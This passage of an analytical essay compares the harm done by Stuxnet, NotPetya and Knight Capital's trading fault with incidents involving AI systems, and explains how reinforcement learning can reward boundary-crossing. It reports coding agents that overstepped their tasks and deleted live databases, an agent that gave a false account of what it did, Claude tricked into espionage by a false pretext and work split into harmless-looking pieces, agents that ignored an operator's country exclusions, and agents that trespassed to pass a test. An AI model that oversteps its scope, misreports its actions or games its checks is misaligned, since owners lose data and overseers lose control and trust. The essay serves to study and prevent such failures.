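Some of the evidence that sounds most damning is weak. The indictment states that the officers celebrated after the attack, but they could have been celebrating the damage in Ukraine before they knew about the rest. It also describes the conspirators as acting "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties", but that is the prosecutors' summary of four years of operations, not a finding about what anyone expected on 27 June. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide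 Deployment*, the press release that accompanied the charges, quotes a senior official accusing Russia of causing unprecedented damage for "small tactical advantages". If that is right, a careful planner would have judged that the advantages didn't justify the damage. But it doesn't show whether the officers weighed the two and went ahead anyway, or never weighed them at all.

Records from before the attack would best show whether the officers misjudged the damage or were indifferent to it. An internal estimate of a few hundred Ukrainian victims would point to misjudgment, and a forecast of worldwide damage that a commander approved would point to indifference. It would also help to know whether anyone had tested the program on a copy of a multinational's network, or had proposed a filter and been overruled. On the day of the attack, the officers stopped delivering new copies at 3:31 p.m.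 Moscow time, but the indictment gives no reason, and the copies already inside Heritage Valley's network went on encrypting files. An attempt to help victims recover would have suggested regret, but the program gave its makers no way to restore the files.

A third possibility is that the officers wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, which would also fit the list of registration numbers. But the public evidence best supports a mixture of the first two explanations, in which the makers knew that NotPetya would spread but cared too little about bystanders to estimate carefully how far, and so may have been surprised by the scale.

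### Why the difference matters for an AI without malice

An AI with no wish to hurt anyone could fail in either way. It might wrongly believe that a network ends at the walls of one office. Or it might understand the network accurately and go ahead anyway, because its training gave it no reason to avoid harming other people. If the check used in training measures only whether a break-in succeeded, an attempt that disables a hospital scores as well as one that doesn't. The AI would then act as if it were indifferent to the harm.

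Misjudgment and indifference need different remedies. Better information can correct a misjudgment, so it would help to give the AI a map of the network, let it run a trial on a copy or have it ask someone who knows. None of this would stop an AI that was indifferent in effect. Its developers would have to change what training rewards, or block the harmful actions from outside. A developer who mistakes indifference for misjudgment could spend a lot of effort supplying facts that don't change what the AI does.

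Ignorance of the harm is easier to tell apart from indifference to it in an AI than in the GRU. Nobody can repeat the NotPetya attack of June 2017 with better-informed officers, but a developer can give an AI the same task many times in a closed test, state in half of the runs exactly who would be harmed, and see whether it stops more often in those runs. If it does, ignorance was at least part of the problem.

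### Limits as separate work

Stuxnet reached computers in more than twice as many countries as were counted for NotPetya, but it did far less damage abroad because it checked for its target before doing harm. Limits on spread do not explain the difference, since both programs moved mainly through local networks and escaped through connections between them. Because of the check, a mistake about how far Stuxnet would travel left most of its accidental victims with little more to do than remove it.

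Stuxnet's makers had selfish reasons to include the check, whatever part conscience played. Code written for the cascades at Natanz would have been useless for sabotaging most other factories, and unexplained breakdowns elsewhere could have exposed the operation. Still, the ability to break into computers was not enough to make the weapon precise. People had to obtain the plans, describe the target and test the description. Langner also suggests that lawyers advised the makers on how to stay within international law.

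To damage a plant's centrifuges subtly, as Stuxnet did, an attacker needs detailed knowledge of the plant, and learns a good deal about what is and isn't the target while acquiring it. NotPetya's makers didn't need such knowledge, because encrypting files does harm on almost any computer. NotPetya is the closer comparison for the AI models of 2026, which are strong at the general skill of breaking into computers and destroying data.

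Langner expected later attackers to save money by dropping the limits. He argued they would choose many similar, poorly defended targets over a single difficult one, without trying to disguise the damage or avoid harming bystanders. AI could make the saving a larger share of an attack's cost by making the break-in cheaper while the limits cost as much as before. This could happen whether a person chooses the targets or an AI agent chooses some of them during the attack.

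Stuxnet's solution is also hard to copy for ordinary work. Its makers had years to describe a single target that changed slowly. An agent that works across a company's computers may meet hundreds of systems in a day, some of which belong to customers or suppliers. Nobody can describe each one in advance, so the agent must either be restricted to a short list of approved systems or recognize for itself which systems are out of bounds.

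## Knight Capital's faulty trading, and coding agents that destroyed live data

The Morris worm, Stuxnet and NotPetya all infected other people's computers. Software that does ordinary work for its owner can also cause heavy losses if nothing stops it in time. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in its trading software. More recently, AI coding agents have deleted databases and files that their users needed. Both kinds of accident happened faster than people could work out what was going wrong.

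Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest description of its accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

### How the program lost count

Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. To buy 500 shares, for example, it might send five orders for 100 shares each. One feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when the count reached the customer's total. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. Without the count,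 Power Peg would no longer stop when a customer's order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new program for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A flag is a setting, here "yes" or "no", that tells software which code to run. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check. On the missed server, setting the flag to "yes" still started Power Peg.

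Knight had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly while the eighth kept sending new ones. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades for each order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

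In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Because of Knight's trading, some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

### Ten million dollars a minute

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes, though the total also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $51 million even if its engineers had found the fault in just five minutes. The SEC's $12 million penalty equaled about 70 seconds of losses.

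Knight's senior staff saw that something was wrong when the market opened, because a large position was building up in an account for trades the system could not match to customer orders. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or send alerts, and it lagged and showed wrong figures when trading was heavy.

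The staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router from the market, even without knowing the cause. But Knight had no procedure for when to do so, and the staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading.

In an attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The code had gone into use that morning, and undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a sudden fault. But orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code the flag started Power Peg on those servers too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

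### The limits that were missing

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades were piling up, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a connected limit would have stopped the router about a second after the faulty trading began.

Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would also have caught the fault. Like the limit on the account, this check would have worked without anyone knowing about Power Peg. Knight had a control that blocked orders priced too far from the market, but it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The SEC added that a second review of the July update could have prevented the accident.

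Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test after real trading resumed on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too.

The 2012 loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and in July 2013 it combined with another trading firm, GETCO. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, it called the case its first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

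### Coding agents that deleted live data

A coding agent writes and runs software on a person's behalf, so it may have access to live data, the records that a business or website is using. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), a freeze on all changes was in force, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. But nothing prevented it from changing the database.

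The agent later told Lemkin that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. It also said he couldn't restore an earlier version, but he recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's instructions described how to undo changes, including changes to databases. The agent was wrong about something it could have looked up, so its account of why it deleted the database deserves little trust. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for an action whether or not it is true. Replit responded by automatically separating live databases from those used for development.

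An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, is better documented because both the company and its hosting provider, Railway, published accounts. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it found login details that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway.

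The agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, without realizing that it also allowed deletions. With a single command, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user had not requested. The explanation fits the task, but the agent produced it after the event, as in the Replit case.

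The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the accident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company later recovered all the data, and Information Age reports that Crane confirmed this.

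The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the setup process had not made the choice obvious. Some people online blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane answered that the agent had found the access itself. Both companies had reasons to shift the blame, but they agree on what the agent did.

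The agent misjudged the volume, a mistake that better information could have corrected. It also exceeded the scope of its task by using a token meant for something else to delete a volume that nobody had asked it to delete. That would have been wrong even if the volume had held only test data.

### An accident with a person watching

In another case, the owner was following the agent's work and let the deletion go ahead. DataTalks.Club runs online courses, and its platform held two and a half years of students' work. The owner, writing as alexeyondata, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. On 26 February 2026, the owner was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to set up a different website. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform relies on a state file, which records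 what it has already built.

The owner had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing systems as if they did not exist and began creating new ones. The owner stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, then gave it an archive from the old computer to help it compare. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then said that deleting everything through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. This seemed logical to the owner, who had not noticed that the file had changed. Terraform deleted the platform, its database and the backups.

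When asked where the database was, the agent answered correctly that it was gone. One of the database's tables had held 1,943,200 rows. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy the owner couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours.

Earlier, the agent had shown better judgment than the owner. It had advised keeping the new website separate from the course platform, but the owner overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Separate setups would probably have protected the students' work from the deletion. The owner took the blame and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

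### The same mistake with newer models

Agents running newer models have made similar mistakes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's post about Claude Opus 5, which had permission to run commands on a website's live database. The agent used a tool that needs a scratch database and wipes it before starting, but gave the tool the address of the live database. The tool wiped all 22 tables. The agent then stopped to check for damage and told the developer at once that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources.

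In September 2026, another developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The agent was rebuilding a testing environment that contained links to folders elsewhere on the computer. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent mistook the links for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The agent also destroyed the record of earlier versions.

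Both reports rest on Reddit posts, one since deleted by its author, so they are weaker evidence than the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club accounts. Still, in all four cases from 2026, the agent made much the same error. It treated something live as disposable, mistaking it for a test volume, a set of duplicates, a scratch database or a temporary folder.

Such accidents also happen with models from companies other than Anthropic. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records complaints from several developers in July 2026. OpenAI had already warned about the risk. People who aren't software developers have lost data too. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how Claude, asked to renumber pages, also deleted a year of the professor's lecture notes. But nobody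 has counted how often agents make these mistakes per hour of work, or compared that rate with the rate for human engineers, who also delete databases by accident. News outlets are also more likely to report a deletion if an AI did it.

It can be unclear whether an accident counts as an AI's mistake. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that an Amazon coding agent caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 by choosing to delete and recreate a system. Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access controls and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Both accounts could be right, because excessive access explains how the agent was able to delete the system but not why it chose to.

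### A fixed rule and a chosen action

Knight's eighth server followed a fixed rule, so it would have made the same mistake whenever an order carried the flag, and a test of the old code would have revealed it. The PocketOS agent could have dealt with the mismatched login details in many ways, including asking Crane, and no line of code required it to delete anything. Abdelwahab describes such an agent as working from an interpretation of its task, and that interpretation can drift. The same task might have ended harmlessly on another run, so a successful trial is weaker evidence about an agent than about a program like Knight's.

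An agent's flexibility can also help. Knight's router could not detect that 19,000 trades for one order made no sense. Claude Opus 5 recognized its mistake within minutes and reported it plainly, whereas Knight's system had sent 97 emails that nobody acted on. Abdelwahab argues that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and can make it worse, but this one stopped. At Knight, people made the fault worse while trying to fix it.

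A faster response would have reduced Knight's losses, which grew by about $10 million for every minute the trading continued. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to react, so only a block beforehand or a way to undo the deletion afterwards could have protected the data. Railway has since chosen the second approach by delaying every deletion for 48 hours.

Knight and PocketOS had each written down a sensible limit, but nothing enforced it. Knight's $2 million limit was not connected to its router, and PocketOS's rule against destructive commands was only text in the agent's instructions. Crane concluded that the systems an agent uses must enforce such rules, because the agent may not follow them.

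That is harder for a coding agent than for a trading program. Knight's program made thousands of times too many trades, so a single numerical limit could have protected the company without blocking legitimate orders. But coding agents often need to delete things. At DataTalks.Club, the owner wanted duplicates removed, so a ban on deletion would have blocked the task. Requiring approval would probably have failed too, since the owner thought the plan was logical. A delay like Railway's would have helped, because it does not require anyone to recognize the wrong deletion in advance.

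## A molecule generator and an AI-run espionage campaign, both directed by people

Nobody at Knight Capital or PocketOS wanted the damage their software did. An AI's inability to choose a sensible aim matters much less when a person wants to cause damage, because the person supplies the aim. An American drug-discovery company illustrated this in an experiment published in 2022 by setting a molecule generator to look for toxic substances. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used its model Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign.

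### A drug-design program set to favor toxicity

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to search for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak at a conference about how such technology could be misused. The invitation led to an experiment, which Ekins, who runs the company, described in 2022 in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, written with his colleague Fabio Urbina and two outside co-authors. Ekins reported there that the company's staff had never thought about misuse before the invitation.

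The company's program proposes new molecules, and other models predict how each would behave in the body. A score based on these predictions steers the program toward better candidates. Normally a molecule gains points for acting on a disease target and loses points for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the researchers rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours, on a server in the company's office, the program listed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new and predicted to be more toxic than the known ones.

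The program searched for high scores, and the researchers decided what earned them, so it had no aim of its own. Urbina told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the run "wasn't any different" from the company's earlier work on medicines. The program originally penalized toxicity, a built-in limit on harm like Stuxnet's check on its target, but the researchers reversed the penalty with a simple change.

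The list was a set of predictions, and nobody made any of the molecules. A model that predicts toxicity learns from substances that people have already measured, so it can be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones. The list included known weapons, which suggests that the scores reflected real toxicity, but we can't tell from this how many of the other candidates were false alarms. A laboratory that made and tested one candidate a day would need about 110 years to get through the list. The program was superhuman at the checkable task of finding molecules that the predictor scored highly, but finding out whether those scores were right would still have been slow.

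In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022) called the danger an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough chemical weapons. If attackers aren't short of ideas, a longer list of candidates helps them little. That objection weakens the experiment as evidence that a new weapon is close, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that a person can quickly turn a program built to avoid harmful molecules into one that looks for them.

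Ekins and his co-authors withheld some details of their method, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. The Swiss laboratory also reviewed the paper before submission. Ekins later listed ten recommendations for preventing such misuse, including keeping a human in the loop and limiting who can use the tools. A human in the loop protects against a program that goes wrong by itself, but not if that human wants the poison, so limits on access matter more for deliberate misuse. Ekins also asked whether the experiment should have taken place at all.

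In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Only about one in 19 worked, but 300 designs are few enough for a laboratory to test. People chose the virus to start from, selected the designs and did the laboratory work. A year later, Anthropic said it had blocked people who were trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, the radio station WDBO reported.

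### How the espionage campaign worked

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using the agent to break into computers. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

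An attack began when a human operator entered a target. Software that the hackers had built then divided the work into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies listed the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them. The operator then read a summary and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in.

Once inside, Claude collected login details and worked out which systems each one opened. It searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by its likely value to an intelligence service. The operator approved the use of stolen login details to move further into a network, at least for the most sensitive systems, and made the final decision about which data to take. Claude also kept records so that an operator could resume an attack days later or hand it to someone else.

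Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the hackers had to deceive it. They claimed to work for a legitimate cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defenses. They also split the work into tasks small enough that each looked harmless on its own. Real security testers use the same tools and look for the same flaws as criminals, but they have the system owner's permission. Claude had no reliable way to check whether the owners had given permission. Its technical work could succeed even though it had misread the situation.

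Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic says that people were needed for perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, while the AI made thousands of requests at the peak of the attack. If a campaign means an attack on one target, people made at most about 180 such decisions across all 30 targets. They probably made fewer, since most of the attacks failed and some would have ended before the later decisions.

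Anthropic does not define the unit of work behind the 80% to 90%, but it gives two examples of how long Claude and the human operator each spent. Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. Claude took two to six hours to extract a database, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time spent on these steps was about 3% to 5%, well below the 10% to 20% of effort that Anthropic gives for the whole operation. The examples leave out the time people spent building the software and choosing targets.

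The human share was small on either measure, but it included the decisions about whom to attack, whether to break in and what to steal. The need for human decisions did not limit the campaign's scale much. An operator spent up to 30 minutes on the two example steps together, so one person could in principle oversee 16 such pairs in an eight-hour day.

### Invented findings

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic describes this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

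Some of these errors are easier to remove than others. The hackers could have automated the password check, because a program can test a password by trying to log in. No comparable test can establish whether a document is secret or whether an intelligence service would care about it. Better software could therefore reduce the need for people to check passwords, but someone would still have to judge the value of the stolen documents.

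The other human decisions are weaker evidence that the AI needed direction. Operators kept control by approving break-ins, but the AI might have decided just as well. An intelligence service would probably want to choose its own targets even if it had a flawless AI, because breaking into a foreign government agency can have diplomatic consequences. To find out how much the AI depended on its operators, someone would have to remove the approvals and see how much worse the attacks became, which criminals came close to doing in 2026.

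### Doubts about Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical indicators, such as internet addresses or traces of malicious files, that would let other organizations look for the same attackers. Outside security researchers criticized the report soon after it appeared. Kevin Beaumont argued that the hackers had not invented anything. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get such dependable work from models that often frustrated everyone else.

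Anthropic's description supports part of Beaumont's point. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing tools, and the code they wrote themselves mostly connected those tools to Claude. Anthropic drew the more worrying conclusion that a group with less money and experience could assemble the same parts. Its account of the invented findings also partly answers Tentler, since the work was evidently not that dependable.

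The announcement also greatly overstated the speed of the attack, giving it as thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake doesn't undermine the rest of the report, but outsiders could not have caught it because only Anthropic had the records.

Anthropic had mixed incentives. A dramatic account advertises its model's abilities, and the company used the report to recommend AI for cyber defense. But it also had to admit that spies had tricked its product. Its records cover only the hackers' use of Claude, so any work they did by hand or with other tools would be missing, and would lower the AI's true share.

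Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more technical detail about other cases, including the names of the malicious programs a Russian espionage group used and indicators for finding them. Other security companies have documented attacks in which AI agents carried out most of the work. These reports make the account of the 2025 campaign easier to believe, although nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the figure of 80% to 90%.

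### Who made each decision

| Decision | Molecule generator | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The researchers wanted to explore how AI could be misused. | The hackers wanted intelligence. |
| Target | The researchers chose what the scores would favor. | The hackers chose the organizations, and Claude picked out valuable systems inside them. |
| Method | The program chose the molecules, using a search procedure that people had built. | Claude found flaws and wrote exploits, and the hackers approved their use. |
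| Checking | Other models predicted toxicity, and nobody tested the predictions in a laboratory. | Claude tested its exploits, and the hackers checked its claims. |
| Stopping | The researchers went no further than a list. | The hackers could stop at each approval, and Anthropic banned their accounts. |

In both cases, people set the aim and the AI worked out most of how to achieve it. In the espionage campaign, people and Claude split the checking roughly by what a program could test. Claude could check whether an exploit worked, while people had to judge whether Claude's findings were real and worth having.

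Neither AI stopped on its own. The hackers did not want to stop either, so Anthropic had to intervene. It took ten days to work out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the affected organizations. The bans cut the hackers off from Claude but did not remove them from networks they had already entered, and some evidence suggested that they had passed their access on to other teams.

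The system with less judgment was also easier to misuse. The molecule generator could not refuse a request or question its purpose, so reversing one part of its score was enough to misuse it. Claude had some ability to recognize harmful requests, so the hackers had to invent a false identity and hide the purpose of each task. The deception worked, but Anthropic eventually detected the attack. An AI with no judgment about aims depends entirely on people for direction, and anyone with access can direct it.

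### Less supervision in 2026

Anthropic reported that by September 2026 the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Free software packages now supplied much of the framework that the Chinese group had built for itself. In most of the operations the company described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the AI had taken. Anthropic selected these cases as its most notable, so they don't show what misuse is usually like.

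One Russian espionage group used AI agents to automate part of its effort to avoid detection. The agents checked whether security products had flagged the group's malicious programs and, if so, altered the programs and checked again until nothing flagged them. The same cycle of attempt and automatic check makes AI good at coding. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. The people still cared a great deal about their targets, which were mostly connected with Ukraine and military drones.

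In one criminal case, attackers broke into a company that provides software to other businesses. In about 34 hours, they copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let them act as users at over 40 client organizations. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) reports that inexperienced Chinese-speaking operators, including university undergraduates, had Claude search for unknown software flaws around the clock and got more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

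Better models explain only part of this. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found none of the misuse on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organized AI agents to do the work, rather than for their technical skill. If so, skill at directing an AI has become more valuable to attackers as AI has taken over the technical tasks.

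### A campaign that ignored its operator's limits

In an attack that began on 31 August 2026, people made even fewer of the individual decisions. A hacker, probably a Russian speaker, exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printing. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes how the hacker used AI to develop the exploits and test them on a private copy of the software. A separate process searched the internet for PaperCut servers to build a list of targets. Hundreds of AI agents then carried out the break-ins, using OpenAI's coding software and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

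The hacker went from an empty workspace to running commands on a real victim's computer in under four hours. The agents compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*. Once the main campaign began, they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds, too fast for anyone to have approved each break-in. The 2025 group had kept human approval and got into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets, although those were probably much better defended.

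The agents were less successful once inside, gaining full control of the network at only 12 of the organizations, or about 3%. But they stole login details from 280 victims, so many of the others may still have been exposed to later attacks. The hacker's goal is not publicly known. Blackpoint Cyber, a security company that investigated the campaign independently, told The Hacker News that the methods fitted someone gaining access for later use, but that it could not confirm this (*PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances*, 2026).

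The hacker also chose targets more loosely, attacking whoever ran PaperCut, whereas the Chinese group in 2025 had named particular organizations. Just over half of the identified victims were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base and not to any special interest in schools. In one American high school, the agents went from first entry to full control of the network in seven minutes.

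But the hacker tried to set one limit, a list of 28 countries to avoid. Most were in the former Soviet region, but the list also included China, Brazil and Turkey. The agents still broke into organizations in several of the listed countries, including Russia, China, Kazakhstan and Pakistan. Markovic reports GreyNoise's view that the agents had departed from their operator's instructions. Another possible cause is an error in the target list, since an internet address doesn't reliably show where an organization is based.

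Either way, the attacks hit organizations that the hacker had tried to exclude. Russian-speaking hackers often leave Russian organizations alone to avoid trouble with the police at home, so hitting them was probably against this hacker's interests, just as NotPetya's damage to Rosneft was against Russia's. A simple program could check each target's country before an attack. If the list was only in the agents' instructions, nothing enforced it, as at PocketOS.

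### From a software fix to an attack without approval

In November 2026 Google described what it believes to be the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls the system behind it exploit_agent. When a software maker releases a fix, the system compares the code before and after to identify the flaw. It then writes an exploit and uses it on sites that have not installed the fix. The system attacked without requesting approval, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026).

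Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google inferred from comments in the code that the operators spoke Russian, but did not name a group. One comment showed the user where to enter the keys for the AI services, so somebody had to set the system up, and people presumably decided which kinds of site it would attack. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the system more modestly than Google did. He told Information Age that it could go from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person steering each step.

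The approvals that the 2025 group kept were therefore not necessary for every kind of attack. The most important change was in the attackers' goal. The Chinese group wanted intelligence from particular organizations, and people had to judge what was valuable. A program can check whether an attacker has broken into a website, so if any vulnerable website will do, invented findings cause little trouble. After a software maker fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most of them, probably written by AI, did not work. A system that tries each exploit automatically can discard the failures without anyone having to read them.

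These attackers also gave up some secrecy in return for speed. Their automated tools leave obvious traces, according to Otto. Langner had predicted that later attackers would care less about hiding. A spy who needs to stay in a government network for months can't make the same trade. Costello thinks that well-funded state groups still have an edge in long operations against particular targets, which is where human judgment is still needed most.

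How much an AI depends on people therefore varies with the aim they give it. Mass break-ins need a person to start them and very little human involvement afterwards, while espionage still needs people to decide what is worth stealing and which risks to take. All of these attackers told their AI to attack somebody, unlike the operators of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

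## How training on checkable results teaches an AI to keep going

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, while trying to score well on a test. The way OpenAI had trained them partly explains this. Reinforcement learning on checkable results makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that passed. It can therefore teach a model to persist with a hard task, and also to go beyond what it is permitted to do when nothing permitted works.

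### One success among sixteen attempts

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task. Fifteen fail the tests and score 0. The other passes and scores 1 because the model opened files it had no permission to use and found the answer there.

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt a weight by comparing it with the rest of its group:

weight = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

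The average score in this group is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is 0.242. The successful attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about +3.9, and each failure gets (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about −0.26. The algorithm then makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely, in proportion to these weights.

The weight applies to everything the model did in the attempt. A single score doesn't distinguish the programming from the unauthorized file access, so training makes both more likely. The model may have opened the files more or less by chance, but after training it will open them more often.

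A rare success gets a larger weight than a common one. If eight honest attempts had also passed, nine of the 16 would have scored 1, and each would have had a weight of only +0.88. Training would still have reinforced the trespass, but it would have reinforced the eight honest solutions equally. If all 16 had failed, every score would have equaled the average and the model would have learned nothing. So when honest work can't solve a task, the model learns nothing from it until an attempt passes by crossing the boundary, which teaches the model to cross it.

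The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behavior spreads under this method. If a fraction π of the attempts show the behavior and their average weight is Ā, its log-weight, a measure of how strongly the model favors it, changes with each batch of attempts by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. With one crossing in 16, π × Ā is 1/16 × 3.87, or 0.24. If four of the 16 later cross the boundary and pass while the rest fail, each has a weight of only 1.73, but the product rises to 0.43. The push grows until about half of the attempts show the behavior. Beam's developers found that a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning helped to predict its frequency afterwards, but that the frequency could change dramatically in between. They made better predictions by also counting how much reward the behavior earned.

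A behavior can spread during training even if it does nothing to earn the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which a simple model picked from a fixed list of actions. The reward depended on the quality of each action, and some actions had a trait that tended to go with quality. That trait became more common during training, while traits that tended to go with poor actions became rarer. A model that succeeds by working through many options might similarly pick up a habit of ignoring warnings if it happened to ignore some during its successful attempts.

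### When crossing the boundary pays

If stopping earns nothing, crossing the boundary pays whenever

p × R > q × C

where p is the chance that crossing leads to a passing score, R is the reward for passing, q is the chance of being caught and C is the penalty. The model doesn't have to do this calculation. If crossings earn more on average than stopping does, training strengthens them.

Suppose crossing succeeds one time in ten and a pass is worth 1 point. If the penalty for being caught is 1 point, crossing raises the expected score as long as checks catch it less than 10% of the time. Raising the penalty to 5 points lowers that threshold to 2%.

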